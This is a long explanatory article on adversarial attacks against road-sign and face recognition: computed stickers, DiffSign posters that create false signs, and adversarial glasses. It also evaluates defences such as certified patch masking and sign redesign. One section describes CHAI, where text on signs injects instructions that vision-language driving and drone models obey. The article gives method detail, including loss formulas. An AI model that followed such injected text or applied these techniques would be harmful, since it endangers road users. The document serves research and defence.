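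| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 100% | left out | left out |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | left out |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

With both changes, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Changing only the sign sizes raised it by about 20 points, and changing only the distances raised it by about 28. The overall share of missed frames greatly understates what an attacker gains by choosing where the pattern works. For RP2, that share rose only from 71.2% to 87.8%, but within the critical distances it rose from 33.1% to 84.6%.

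When the group varied the tracker and the braking force for FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the original version of the attack caused violations on 18% of drives on average, and on 50% under one combination of settings. The redesigned version averaged 98%. Braking force matters because a car that brakes gently has to start earlier, when the sign is further away and harder to detect.

These simulated cars used ordinary tracking, but spatial memorization might not have kept them from crossing the line. The redesigned FTE pattern never hid the sign from YOLO v3 between 5 and 10 m, so a production car with spatial memorization would probably detect the sign at that range and display it correctly. By the standard of the 2025 tests, the attack would have failed. At 30 mph, however, the car would already be too close to stop, and the simulated cars crossed the line on every drive.

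The right standard depends on how the car uses the sign. If the car only displays the sign to the driver, it may be enough for the sign to appear before the car passes it. A car that brakes by itself has to recognize the sign before the point where it must start braking.

The redesigned attacks suggest a possible danger but do not show that it exists on the road. The attacker had complete knowledge of the detector, and in the 2025 tests such patterns rarely transferred to production cars. Wang and colleagues also wrote that the effect on real driving systems was still unclear. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites their 2023 results as a reason to test attacks on physical vehicles that react to what their cameras detect. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) likewise checks whether a car comes to a complete stop, as well as counting false stop-sign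 detections.

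## Printed patterns that are read as road signs

In an appearing attack, the attacker displays a picture that people take for an advert or graffiti but a car detects as a road sign. The picture can be on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt, so the attacker also chooses where the false sign appears. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could make a car brake hard in fast traffic. Because the attacker doesn't alter any real signs, inspecting them would not reveal the attack, and laws against tampering with signs may not apply.

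In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues used printed patterns on an office wall to make a detector report stop signs, but the camera stayed within 3 m. A pattern has to work from much further away to affect a moving car.

### From pixel patterns to generated pictures

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, designed one poster to work both near and far. From a distance, the whole poster covers only a few pixels, while close up its centre alone covers as many. Their program nests one pattern inside another by adjusting the whole surface when the simulated poster looks small and only the centre when it looks large. Both patterns target the part of the YOLO v3 detector that detects small objects, which relies on few pixels and is easier to fool. On a cloudy day, a 60 cm poster made the detector report a stop sign in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 m, at angles of up to 60 degrees.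 From straight ahead, it worked in over 80% of frames at distances up to 25 m. In bright sun, the success rate fell quickly beyond 15 m, which the group attributes to reflections. Filmed from a car at 30 km/h, the poster worked in 76% of frames on a straight road and 78% at a crossroads.

Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, used text-to-image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture that fits a written description, instead of optimising pixels. They requested stop signs with the wrong shape, colour, word or surface pattern. For one diffusion model, five detectors still found a stop sign in an average of 88% of the pictures with a wrong word and 32% of those meant to have all four features wrong. In a survey of 82 people, only 7% of answers identified the wrong-word pictures as stop signs. The researchers also showed 11 printed pictures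 to a Tesla Model 3, which recognised eight as stop signs.

Sato and colleagues attribute this partly to subtle features that networks use but people don't notice. A simpler explanation for the wrong-word pictures is that a red octagon is still much like a stop sign if the detector relies little on the word. The 32% is better evidence for hidden features, but only if the diffusion model removed all the visible ones, and such models do not always follow a description.

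The surroundings also affect whether a detector reads a picture as a stop sign. Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *MAGIC*, pasted the pictures that Sato's group released into street photos and ran YOLO v5 on them. The detector generally reported fewer false stop signs in the street photos than on a black background. It reported one picture as a stop sign with 80% confidence in one street but did not detect it in another. This test was digital, so it does not refute the Tesla result, but the car might have recognised more or fewer than eight prints in a different street.

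### How DiffSign steers a picture

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, combined the two approaches in a method called DiffSign. A diffusion model generates the picture, guided by a detector's gradient. The program keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the starting noise and a list of numbers that normally represents an empty description.

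In each round, the program cuts the main object out of the generated picture and pastes it into a street photo. It varies the position and view, a form of expectation over transformation (EOT). The detector then proposes boxes, and the program keeps the $k$ boxes that overlap most with the pasted object. Their detection loss is

$$L_d = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max(0,\, \tau - c_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the detector's confidence that box $i$ contains the chosen sign and $\tau$ is the confidence it needs to report one. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and three boxes score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. They contribute 0.09, 0.01 and 0, so the loss is about 0.033. Once every box clears the threshold, the loss is zero and no longer pushes the picture to look more like a sign.

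Without the restriction to overlapping boxes, the detector found many of the false signs in the background instead of on the object, and the success rate for stop signs in digital tests fell from 82.2% to 19.2%.

The detection loss has a flaw of its own, which is that a real stop sign would satisfy it perfectly. If people can read "STOP" on the picture, driver and car agree about what they see, and the attacker has merely made a fake sign. Ma and colleagues therefore disqualify such pictures. They add a second loss based on CLIP, a network that computes embeddings for both pictures and captions and places matching ones close together:

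$$L_s = 1 - \cos\big(E_i(X),\, E_t(\rho_m)\big)$$

Here $E_i(X)$ is the embedding of the picture and $E_t(\rho_m)$ is the embedding of a shortened description. For a stop sign with a ghost painted on it, the shortened description includes only the ghost. The program minimises $L_s + \lambda L_d$, where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the disguise and the attack. Without $L_s$, the success rate rose slightly, to 88.6%, but the word "STOP" often came back.

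An attacker can control the style in two ways. The program can start from a chosen picture instead of random noise, by running the diffusion process backwards to find the noise that would produce it. It can also start from a picture of a real sign and change part of the description, for instance to replace a number with a robot. The second option helps most with Chinese speed limit signs, which the diffusion model has learned little about. It raised the attack's success rate from 14.6% to 82.5% for these signs, but only from 82.2% to 85.8% for stop signs. Starting from a chosen picture gave a success rate of about 66% for both.

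### Posters in front of a camera and two cars

For the physical test, Ma and colleagues printed 60 by 60 cm posters and filmed them outdoors from several angles, at distances from 30 m down to 0. The table shows the share of frames in which YOLO v5, the detector used to guide the design of the pictures, detected the false sign.

| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
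| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 83.3% is the average for these two signs. The speed limit worked almost every time, while the stop sign averaged about 69%. The group also tested four other signs: "No Entry", "Children Crossing", and limits of 40 and 60 km/h.

The stop-sign poster transferred well to six other detectors, fooling them in 64% to 100% of frames on a sunny day from straight ahead. YOLO v4, the hardest to fool, reported the false sign in every frame within 10 m but in only 17% of frames beyond 25 m.

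A digital comparison on eight detectors suggests that the older pixel patterns depend much more on the detector they were made for. The poster by Zhao and colleagues succeeded in 98.6% of cases on YOLO v3, the detector it was made for, but in at most 20.4% on the other seven. DiffSign's success rates ranged from 42% to 100%. Pictures made with Sato's method averaged 15.3% without the word "STOP" and 45.8% with it. Ma's group made those pictures from DiffSign's descriptions, so the results may understate how well Sato's method works.

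The group then tried the posters on two production cars from leading brands. One could not recognize stop signs, so the tests used a 5 km/h speed-limit sign and, on one car, a "Children Crossing" sign. On a sunny afternoon, the researchers placed the poster ahead of the car or off to the side and drove past it ten times in each scenario. They moved the car away between drives to clear its memory. An observer in the back seat saw the false sign on the car's display in 97% of drives. The paper does not give the total number of drives, but 29 of 30 or 58 of 60 would round to 97%.

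This is by far the strongest result against production cars of any printed pattern described so far, but the group did not try other pictures on the same cars, so the test does not show how much the steering contributed. Sato's unsteered pictures had already fooled a Tesla in eight cases out of 11. Ma and colleagues also argue that a car's memory could raise the stop sign's success rate at night from 47.8% to 100%, but they did not test this on a car.

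The 97% figure also comes from the group's own test. The paper lists no journal or conference that has reviewed it, whereas Sato's study appeared in 2024 at CVPR, a peer-reviewed computer vision conference. Two of the DiffSign researchers had worked on both Sato's study and the 2025 tests of hiding attacks, so the three studies are not fully independent. The group did not name the car brands, which makes the test hard for others to repeat, but it has promised to release its code and pictures.

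### From the display to the brakes

The observer recorded only what the display showed, so Ma and colleagues used a simulator to test whether a false stop sign would make a self-driving car stop. The simulated car made ten drives per pattern from random starting positions. It stopped every time for DiffSign's picture and never for the poster by Zhao and colleagues or for pictures made with Sato's method. With only ten drives, a picture that stopped the car 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of stopping it on every drive.

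The group attributes the difference to detection range. YOLO v3 detected DiffSign's false sign from as far as 30 m but the older poster only from about 15 m, which left too little time to influence the car's decision. According to Wang and colleagues, if a car has spatial memorization, detecting a false sign at any point in the approach can be enough for the car to display it. A false sign can therefore appear on the display even when the car detects it too late to stop.

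### What people see

Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether each picture contained a real sign and whether it was likely to appear in daily life.

| Picture | Saw a real sign | Likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 90% | not reported |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |
| Poster by Zhao and colleagues | 21% | 12% |
| Sato's method, without "STOP" | 26% | 18% |
| Sato's method, with "STOP" | 68% | 63% |

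Of the patterns that people did not mistake for signs, DiffSign's pictures looked the most natural. But most participants considered them unlikely to appear in daily life, so calling them stealthy overstates the result. The participants were also looking at still images, not driving. A driver has less time to wonder about a strange picture, but may also be more likely to mistake it for a real sign.

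In a separate test, the group showed 100 people pictures of stop signs that each lacked one feature. Without the word "STOP", 19% of people's answers identified a stop sign, while the detector identified one in 82% of cases. Without the octagonal shape, the figures were 35% for people and 62% for the detector. The most effective disguise therefore changes the word and keeps most of the rest of the sign.

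### Why cars that resist hiding attacks can still report false signs

The 97% figure is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that 28 of the 30 hiding combinations they tried on cars failed. With spatial memorization, a hiding attack has to work throughout the car's approach, whereas an appearing attack needs only one false detection.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because one car without it also resisted every hiding pattern. The patterns probably also differ in how well they transfer. The hiding attacks used pixel patterns computed on particular detectors, whereas DiffSign's pictures can keep a sign's outline and colours, which almost any sign reader is likely to rely on.

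Making a detector more sensitive also makes real signs harder to hide and false ones easier to create. When Zhao and colleagues ran their outdoor videos through Mask R-CNN, a detector they had not targeted, the hiding attack worked in 9% of frames and the appearing attack in 56%. They suggest that training had made Mask R-CNN very sensitive to stop signs. A manufacturer that prefers an occasional false sign to a missed one would accept the same trade-off. Zhao and colleagues' explanation fits Wang and colleagues' guess that the only car their patterns fooled may have been tuned to avoid false alarms.

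Nobody can yet say how much each explanation contributes, because the two studies used different patterns and sign types, and neither tested both kinds of attack on its cars.

### Signs that a driving model obeys

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and responds in text. One of them, DriveLM, has the model answer a series of questions about the road before it chooses an action. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked such systems using signs with readable text. The model reads the text correctly but follows it as an instruction, even though anyone could have put the sign there.

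DiffSign makes a detector report a sign that isn't there. A text sign relies on the system following written instructions, so it doesn't work this way on a detector that only locates and labels objects. The text doesn't need to be disguised from the software, and a passer-by can read it.

The wording of a sign is not always enough to change the model's decision. In one example, the model stopped for pedestrians despite the sign, but drove on when the same word appeared in other colours. The attack program therefore searches for the wording together with the colour, font, size and position. It tests each candidate on several pictures of a scene, so that the sign also works in pictures the attacker has not seen. The attack is black-box, but it assumes that the attacker knows the operator's written instructions to the model.

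The attack's highest success rates in simulation were 81.8% on DriveLM, 72.8% on a drone choosing where to land and 95.5% on CloudTrack, which tracks objects from a drone. On a real robotic vehicle, the highest rate was at least 87%. The signs also transferred to other models, with an average success rate above 70%. They worked in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish. These results show a serious weakness in the tested systems, but none comes from a production car.

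UC Santa Cruz (2026), where most of the researchers work, calls the study the first academic exploration of such attacks on AI systems that control machines. An earlier method, SceneTAP, had already used text in real scenes to mislead vision-language models. According to *CHAI*, it changed what a model reported about a scene but had limited success in changing the model's commands. Burbano and colleagues' signs were up to ten times as effective as SceneTAP in some tasks.

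Work in 2026 extended these attacks to other kinds of robot software. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists PINA, which inserts instructions into navigation systems and was tested only in simulation. It also lists TRAP, which was tested both in simulation and physically. TRAP uses an adversarial patch to redirect the written reasoning of a model that controls a robot's movements. It combines the two mechanisms, because a printed pattern replaces readable text but still acts on the model's reasoning.

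## Defences tested against glasses and stickers

Researchers computed most of the patterns described so far to attack undefended networks. Developers can retrain a network on adversarial images or try to remove the pattern before the image reaches the network, and some researchers have proposed changing the road signs instead. An attacker who knows about a defence can optimise a new pattern against it, so a test with patterns made earlier shows only how well the defence works against attackers who don't take it into account.

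### Why training on faint changes does not stop the glasses

In adversarial training, the program attacks each training picture and then corrects the network's errors on the attacked version:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$ that most increases the error $L$ on a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$, without moving any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to keep the error low even with this change.

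Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the picture and returns the classifier's most common answer. A faint pattern that changes the answer for one copy may not change it for most of them.

Both methods were developed to defend against small changes spread over the whole picture. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested them against the 2016 glasses and the black and white stop-sign stickers. The researchers edited the patterns into image files and gave the attacker full knowledge of the network. With no defence and no attack, their face network correctly identified which of ten people was shown in 98.9% of test photos.

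Against strong glasses attacks, the best adversarially trained network recognised fewer than 40% of the photos. It recognised fewer than 70% without any attack, so the defence reduced accuracy even when nobody wore the glasses. With smoothing, accuracy was below 20% against fairly weak attacks and often near zero against strong ones. On 40 pictures of stop signs, the best adversarial training stayed below 50% accuracy against the stronger sticker attacks, while smoothing reached slightly more than 60%.

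The same networks did resist the attacks they were trained against. One version was still 73.6% accurate when an attack changed pixel values across the whole face by up to 8 steps out of 255, while the undefended network's accuracy fell to zero. In the linear example from the beginning, changing every value by 8 steps moves the total as far as changing only the values inside the glasses frame by 123 steps, so the glasses don't need a far larger total change to succeed. Wu and colleagues concluded that the training had prepared the networks for the wrong kind of attack.

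### Training on the worst rectangle

Their alternative keeps adversarial training but replaces the faint changes with a rectangle. For each training picture, the program takes three steps:

1. It slides a plain grey rectangle over the picture and finds the position that raises the network's error most.
2. It fixes the rectangle there and uses the gradient to find the most harmful pattern inside it.
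3. It updates the weights so that the network gives the correct label despite the rectangle.

Optimising a separate pattern for the rectangle at every position would take too long, so the program chooses the position first. A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist 30 positions on a face or 10 on a sign and tries only those. The rectangle covered about 10% of a face picture and 5% of a sign picture.

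After this training, the network read more than 90% of the stickered stop signs correctly, or about 85% with the faster version. It still recognised every unaltered stop sign. Its accuracy on all types of sign was about 95%, compared with 98.7% for the undefended network. The face network also resisted the glasses far better, although its training had included only rectangles. *FACESEC* reports this improvement as 80%.

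*FACESEC* then tested whether the protection extends to other faces, accessories and networks. It used the rectangle method to retrain five networks to recognise 100 people each. It then attacked the networks with digital versions of the glasses, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and a face mask with a coarse colour grid that could be reproduced on fabric.

The masks still fooled four of the five retrained networks more than 70% of the time. VGGFace, the type of network that Wu and colleagues had defended, recognised more than 70% of people with glasses or stickers but remained very vulnerable to masks. The masks' success rate against FaceNet fell from 100% to 24%, but the training helped that network much less against glasses and stickers. The mask's larger area therefore cannot by itself explain why the defence fails. A developer has to test the defence on the network that the product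 will use, with every accessory that an attacker might wear.

### How much secrecy helps

A developer can also make an attack harder by keeping the system secret. *FACESEC* measured this by giving the attacker different amounts of information about the five networks before retraining. The table shows how often adversarial glasses dodged recognition. The numbers after ArcFace indicate network size.

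| Network | Attacker knows neither | Knows training photos | Knows network design | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 23% | 28% | 70% | 99% |
| FaceNet | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| ArcFace18 | 6% | 6% | 44% | 100% |
| ArcFace50 | 9% | 12% | 44% | 99% |
| ArcFace101 | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |

Knowing the design helped the attacker much more than having the training photos. A company that builds its product on a freely available design therefore gives attackers the more useful information, even if it never publishes its training data.

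These networks chose among known people. Secrecy gave much less protection to systems that compare embeddings. Glasses made without knowledge of the training data or network design still let wearers dodge such versions of VGGFace in 79% of cases and of FaceNet in 54%.

### A guarantee against one patch

These tests don't rule out a better attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for certain pictures, no pattern within stated limits can change the answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gets this guarantee by covering parts of the picture.

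Covering a patch removes its effect, whatever is printed on it, but the defender doesn't know where the patch is. The method therefore uses a set of masks, chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it lies. If the masks have width $m$ and each starts $s$ pixels after the previous one, they are sure to cover any patch up to width $p$ when

$$m \ge p + s - 1$$

Suppose the picture is a strip 12 pixels wide and the patch is at most 2 pixels wide. If the masks move in steps of 3 pixels, they must be 4 pixels wide. Mask A covers pixels 1–4, B covers 4–7, C covers 7–10 and D covers 9–12. The last step is shorter because the strip ends at pixel 12. Without the overlap, a patch on pixels 4 and 5 would lie partly outside both A and B.

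The program then works as follows:

1. It puts each mask on the picture in turn and records the network's answers. If they all agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it finds the most common answer and examines each mask that gave a different one. It leaves that mask in place and adds every mask from the set as a second mask.
3. If all the answers with two masks agree, it returns that answer. If not, it discards the answer from the first mask.
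4. If it has discarded every minority answer, it returns the most common answer from the first round.

Suppose the strip shows a stop sign and the attacker has put a patch on pixels 4 and 5. Only mask B covers the whole patch.

| First mask | Answer | Answers after adding A, B, C and D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yield | Yield, stop, yield, speed limit | Discarded |
| B | Stop | Stop, stop, stop, stop | Returned |
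| C | Speed limit | Not tested | Most common answer |
| D | Speed limit | Not tested | Most common answer |

A simple majority vote would have returned "speed limit". The second round finds the right answer because a wrong one always leads to disagreement. If the first mask leaves any of the patch visible, one of the second masks will cover the patch and change the answer to "stop". If the first mask already covers the patch, all the second masks will give the same answer.

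The proof requires only that the network recognise the unattacked picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. Developers can check this on labelled test pictures without simulating any attack. The share of pictures that pass is the certified robust accuracy, which *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes as a lower bound on accuracy under patch attack. The check cannot establish whether a particular sign ahead of a car is safe, because it requires the correct label.

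### What the guarantee costs

Xiang and colleagues tested the defence on ImageNet, a collection of photos of 1,000 kinds of object. The table shows the results for their best network, a vision transformer that was correct 84.8% of the time without the defence. The patch is a square that the attacker can place anywhere.

| Patch area | Accuracy without an attack | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
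| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 8% | Above 80% | 46.1% |
| 25% | Above 80% | 20.5% |

PatchCleanser reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures only slightly. For a patch covering 2% of the picture, it certified more than twice as many pictures as the best earlier method, which certified 26.0%. It works with any classifier, while most earlier methods needed networks that process only small parts of the picture at a time, which made them less accurate.

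Certified accuracy falls for larger patches because the masks hide more of the object. A 2% patch measures 32 × 32 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture. With 36 masks, the formula makes each mask 64 × 64 pixels, so two of them can hide about 16% of the picture. The number of classes also affects certified accuracy, which was 96.4% for a 2% patch on a set of only ten classes. A sign reader with a few dozen distinct signs might therefore do better than the ImageNet results suggest, but Xiang and colleagues did not test road signs or faces.

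Checking one picture with 36 masks took 0.67 seconds on average, during which a car at 30 mph covers 9 m. Using fewer masks cut the time to 0.08 seconds, but the masks had to be larger, and certified accuracy for a 2% patch fell to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest using several processors at once or checking only some frames of a video. *PatchCURE* (2023) aims to reduce computation by allowing masks on the network's intermediate results, not only on the picture.

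*PatchDEMUX* (2025) still called PatchCleanser the state of the art among certified patch defences for pictures with a single label. It extends the method to classifiers that name several objects in one picture. A car's detector also has to locate each object, so neither method's guarantee applies to it directly.

### Several stickers, or one pair of glasses

The basic guarantee covers one square patch no larger than the defender expected. A defender can add masks for other shapes, but this lowers the certified accuracy. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 68.2% for a square covering 1% of the image and 49.8% when the attacker could choose any rectangle of the same area. It was 63.2% for one 2% square and 45.8% for two 1% squares in different places.

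Two patches are harder to defend against because the masks have to cover both at once. With 36 mask positions, there are 666 ways to place two masks, including both in the same place, so the first round needs far more computation. The certificate also requires the network to recognise the object with four masks on it instead of two.

Glasses pose a different problem for the method because they stretch across the face. The 2016 frames covered only about 6.5% of the picture. If the smallest rectangle around them is 160 × 60 pixels, a mask of that size would hide 19% of the picture, including both eyes. The method also allows a mask in the shape of the frames, which would hide much less, but the attacker could switch to differently shaped frames or a forehead sticker.

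Other defences try to find the patch by searching for an area with dense detail, or for the area that most influences the network, and then blank or smooth that area. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (Zhao and Stamm, 2021) explains why this fails against the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. The stickers are plain black and white, so they contain little detail, and they work together with the rest of the sign. On a pedestrian crossing sign, the stickers shifted the most influential area away from the sign, so blanking that area would have left them in place. On a speed limit sign, the network relied on almost the whole sign, so blanking would have erased the number too.

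Researchers bought six American road signs and put stickers on them in 90 combinations, each designed to make a network mistake a different true label for a false one. The undefended network misread all 90 combinations in photos taken from the front. An existing defence that smooths detailed areas corrected none of them, and one based on digital watermarking corrected 22%. A filter that removes small details from the whole picture corrected 38% but made the network misread a third of the unaltered signs.

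The table gives the best results for the defences that Zhao and Stamm designed, which depend on what the defender knows.

| Defender's knowledge | What the defence does | Signs corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker positions | Turns light areas there black and dark areas white | 92% |
| Attack method | Predicts the positions and fills them in from their surroundings | 70% |
| Nothing | Fills in random blocks in 100 copies and combines the answers | 41% |

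The 92% is possible only in principle, since a real defender would not know where the stickers are. To predict the positions in the second case, the program treats the network's top answer as the attacker's chosen label and the next three answers as candidates for the real sign. It then works out where the attack would place stickers to make the network misread each candidate as the top answer. This caused no errors on unaltered signs, but the test included only six. The third defence took about 0.4 seconds per picture.

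Testing on real photos was more realistic than editing stickers into image files. Wu and colleagues had argued that edited patterns are the harder test, because a printed pattern must still work after being printed and photographed from different views. Zhao and Stamm found that defences behaved very differently on real and simulated photos, so a defence that works in simulation may not work on real stickers. But their own test is also limited, because they computed the stickers for the undefended network. An attacker who knew that the car fills in the likely sticker positions could place the stickers elsewhere.

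### Redesigning the signs

Training on rectangles has the same weakness against several stickers. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, attacked a network trained this way with four small squares. The attack placed each square where it raised the error most, then optimised the colours. Together the squares covered about 5% of the picture, as did the single rectangle used in training. The network read 67.5% of the attacked signs correctly, fewer than under any other patch attack in the comparison.

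The group's proposed defence changes the signs as well as the network. Road signs follow an official standard, so a government could choose a version that is harder to attack. The program looks for a set of sign designs $S$ and network weights $\theta$ that work well together:

$$\min_{S,\,\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\Big[\max_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the outer part of the formula can also change the signs in the pictures. The sign's outline and red border stay the same so that drivers still know whether it is a warning or a prohibition. The program first chooses a symbol for each sign from the original and five alternatives, such as different drawings of a bicycle. It trains a network for each option and keeps the symbol that best resists attacks.

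Next, it optimises the symbols' colours. In each round, it trains the network briefly, attacks pictures of one type of sign and uses the gradient to calculate how a small change in colour would affect the error on those attacked pictures. It then changes the colour slightly and moves on to the next sign.

The group used only digital stickers and tested seven signs from a German dataset, including "no overtaking", "slippery road" and "children". It generated 22,050 pictures by inserting the symbols into 14 photographed road scenes and varying the light, blur and other conditions.

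| Network | Signs | Correct without an attack | Correct under the four-sticker attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Original | 95.8% | 67.5% |
| ResNet | Redesigned | 97.1% | 83.9% |
| MobileNet | Original | 92.5% | 45.3% |
| MobileNet | Redesigned | 95.6% | 69.9% |

Both networks trained on rectangles, so the redesign's gains are in addition to those from that defence. The redesign also improved accuracy without an attack, whereas many defences reduce it. Choosing the colours helped more than choosing the symbols. Random colours or a set of seven very different colours helped less, so making the signs more colourful would not be enough. The ResNet network still misread about one attacked sign in six.

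In an online test with 108 participants, those who saw the redesigned signs identified 93% correctly, compared with 94% for those who saw the original ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, participants first saw a list explaining every sign and then chose from seven answers. Drivers would have to recognise the new signs at speed without a list. Shua and colleagues also leave open whether colour-blind people could read them.

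Calculating the new designs took about 23 hours on one graphics processor. Replacing the signs would take far longer, because a country would have to change its standard and then its existing signs. Until it had replaced them all, cars would have to read both versions, and an attacker could target an old sign. Shua and colleagues say their method is not ready for use on roads, partly because they tested only seven signs out of at least 43. They suggest number plates might be easier to start with.

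*RED* (2024), another redesign proposal, also tested printed signs, using photographs of redesigned stop, speed limit and other signs taken at different times of day, from different distances and in different light. Neither proposal addresses posters that create false signs, because an attacker could copy the new design as easily as the old one.

### Checks outside the network

A car can compare several frames before it accepts a sign, but a rule that protects it against one kind of attack makes it more vulnerable to the other. In the earlier example with 20 frames, an appearing attack with a per-frame success rate of 10% produced a false sign on 88% of drives. If the frames are independent, requiring ten detections instead of one reduces this to about one drive in 140,000.

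The stricter rule makes it easier to hide a real sign. An attack that works in 90% of frames would hide the sign on almost every drive, instead of on 12% of drives. The rule also does little against a strong attack that makes a false sign appear. DiffSign's false 5 km/h sign fooled the detector in more than 96% of frames, so it would easily pass the rule.

A car can check its camera's reading against a map, which is an independent source for the speed limit. This check could have caught the 85 mph reading that McAfee's tape caused on a 35 mph sign. But maps go out of date and roadworks can bring temporary limits, so a car that always followed the map would miss new or temporary limits. Always using the camera's reading instead would remove the map's protection. Accepting only readings below the mapped limit would block the 85 mph reading but let through a false 5 km/h sign on a motorway.

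Other sensors help only if they measure something that the attacker has not changed. Lidar measures distance, so it might expose a false sign that is part of a flat wall or the back of a van, but not a poster cut to the right shape and mounted on a post. A liveness check may pass someone in adversarial glasses because the wearer is a live person.

A second network may detect an attack on the first, as in the 2026 road test, where one network missed a stop sign that another still detected. The attacker can respond by optimising the pattern against both. A system can also check whether a picture's content fits the label. Ma and colleagues argue that false signs with readable words or numbers are vulnerable to ContraNet, a defence that uses the picture's meaning. Their own method, DiffSign, suppresses such text, so this kind of check would have less evidence to use.

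A system that cannot classify an image can refer it to a person. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, raises an alarm when it detects a possible patch but does not recover the right answer. Because this is an easier task, it reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3% on ImageNet for a 2% patch, according to Xiang and colleagues, but with lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. When the two defences were about equally accurate on ordinary pictures, both had a certified accuracy of about 60%.

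An alarm works well at a staffed entrance, where a guard can ask the visitor to take off the glasses. It particularly hinders someone trying to dodge recognition, because it draws attention to them. A driverless car may have nobody to respond to an alarm, and an attacker who can't make the car misread a sign could still set off the alarm in every passing car.

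## What the attacks mean for security, privacy and law

A thief with a stolen phone, a fraudster opening a bank account and a protester walking past a police camera could all use a pattern that fools face recognition. A saboteur could use one against cars that read road signs. But each of them has easier options, so a computed pattern is worth the trouble only if it does something those options can't.

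### Easier ways to the same result

Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can remove or cover it, which works on every car, whereas computed stickers mostly failed on production cars. The advantage of a computed sticker is that people can still read the sign, so human drivers keep stopping and have little reason to report it. Because the sticker affects only cars that rely on their cameras, it could suit someone who wants to cause accidents with driverless cars in particular, but it is nearly useless against ordinary traffic.

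A thief who has watched the owner type the passcode can unlock any phone without a photo of the owner, a printer or a surrogate model. Even if RealAI's claim about 19 Android phones is right, the glasses would help only a thief who hasn't seen the passcode.

When a bank checks identity remotely, it sees only what the applicant's device sends, so a fraudster can replace the whole image and doesn't need to print anything. In 2026, WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, described a test in which ESET's Jake Moore invented a face using AI-generated images and free software. A bank's identity check accepted the face as a genuine person, and Moore opened a real account. He then closed it and informed the bank, which has since blocked the method. This account comes from the company that ran the test, which did not name the bank or give the number of attempts.

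Moore also added himself to a face recognition watchlist at a busy London station and walked through the monitored area. Software replaced his face with Tom Cruise's in the camera feed, and the system never flagged him. The test shows what someone with access to the video could do, not whether a disguise would work, because an ordinary passer-by cannot alter the feed. WeLiveSecurity does not mention whether the system recognised Moore without the face swap.

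Real fraudsters have used simple methods too. The US standards institute NIST describes some cases in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), its taxonomy of attacks on AI. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks and claim unemployment benefits, using masks, deepfakes and pictures or videos of other people. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later got fake driving licences past the same service by wearing wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

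### No known case outside a test

There appears to be no public report of anyone using adversarial glasses or computed stickers to commit a crime. This is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because such an attack could easily go unnoticed. When a dodging attack works, the system records a stranger or nothing, and if the glasses look ordinary, the wearer can blame the software. A sticker on a sign looks like graffiti, and a driver who brakes for the sign may never learn that the car missed it. Impersonation leaves more traces, since the victim may notice a login or missing money, but an investigator would need the camera's picture to discover how it happened.

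If one incident in 100 were discovered and published, the chance of having no reports would be 37% after 100 incidents and under 1% after 500. The lack of published reports therefore makes widespread use unlikely, but it is weak evidence against occasional use. It also does not show that the attacks fail, since criminals with easier methods would have little reason to try them.

### What a failure costs and who would notice

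When a phone or bank wrongly accepts a face, no human is watching, and one person usually bears the loss. The danger is impersonation, since dodging recognition would only lock the wearer out. A staffed checkpoint is easier to protect because a guard can make people remove accessories, which a phone cannot do. According to the trade magazine SC Magazine, the researchers who designed the glasses presented their findings to the US airport security agency and recommended that it ask people to remove glasses and jewellery.

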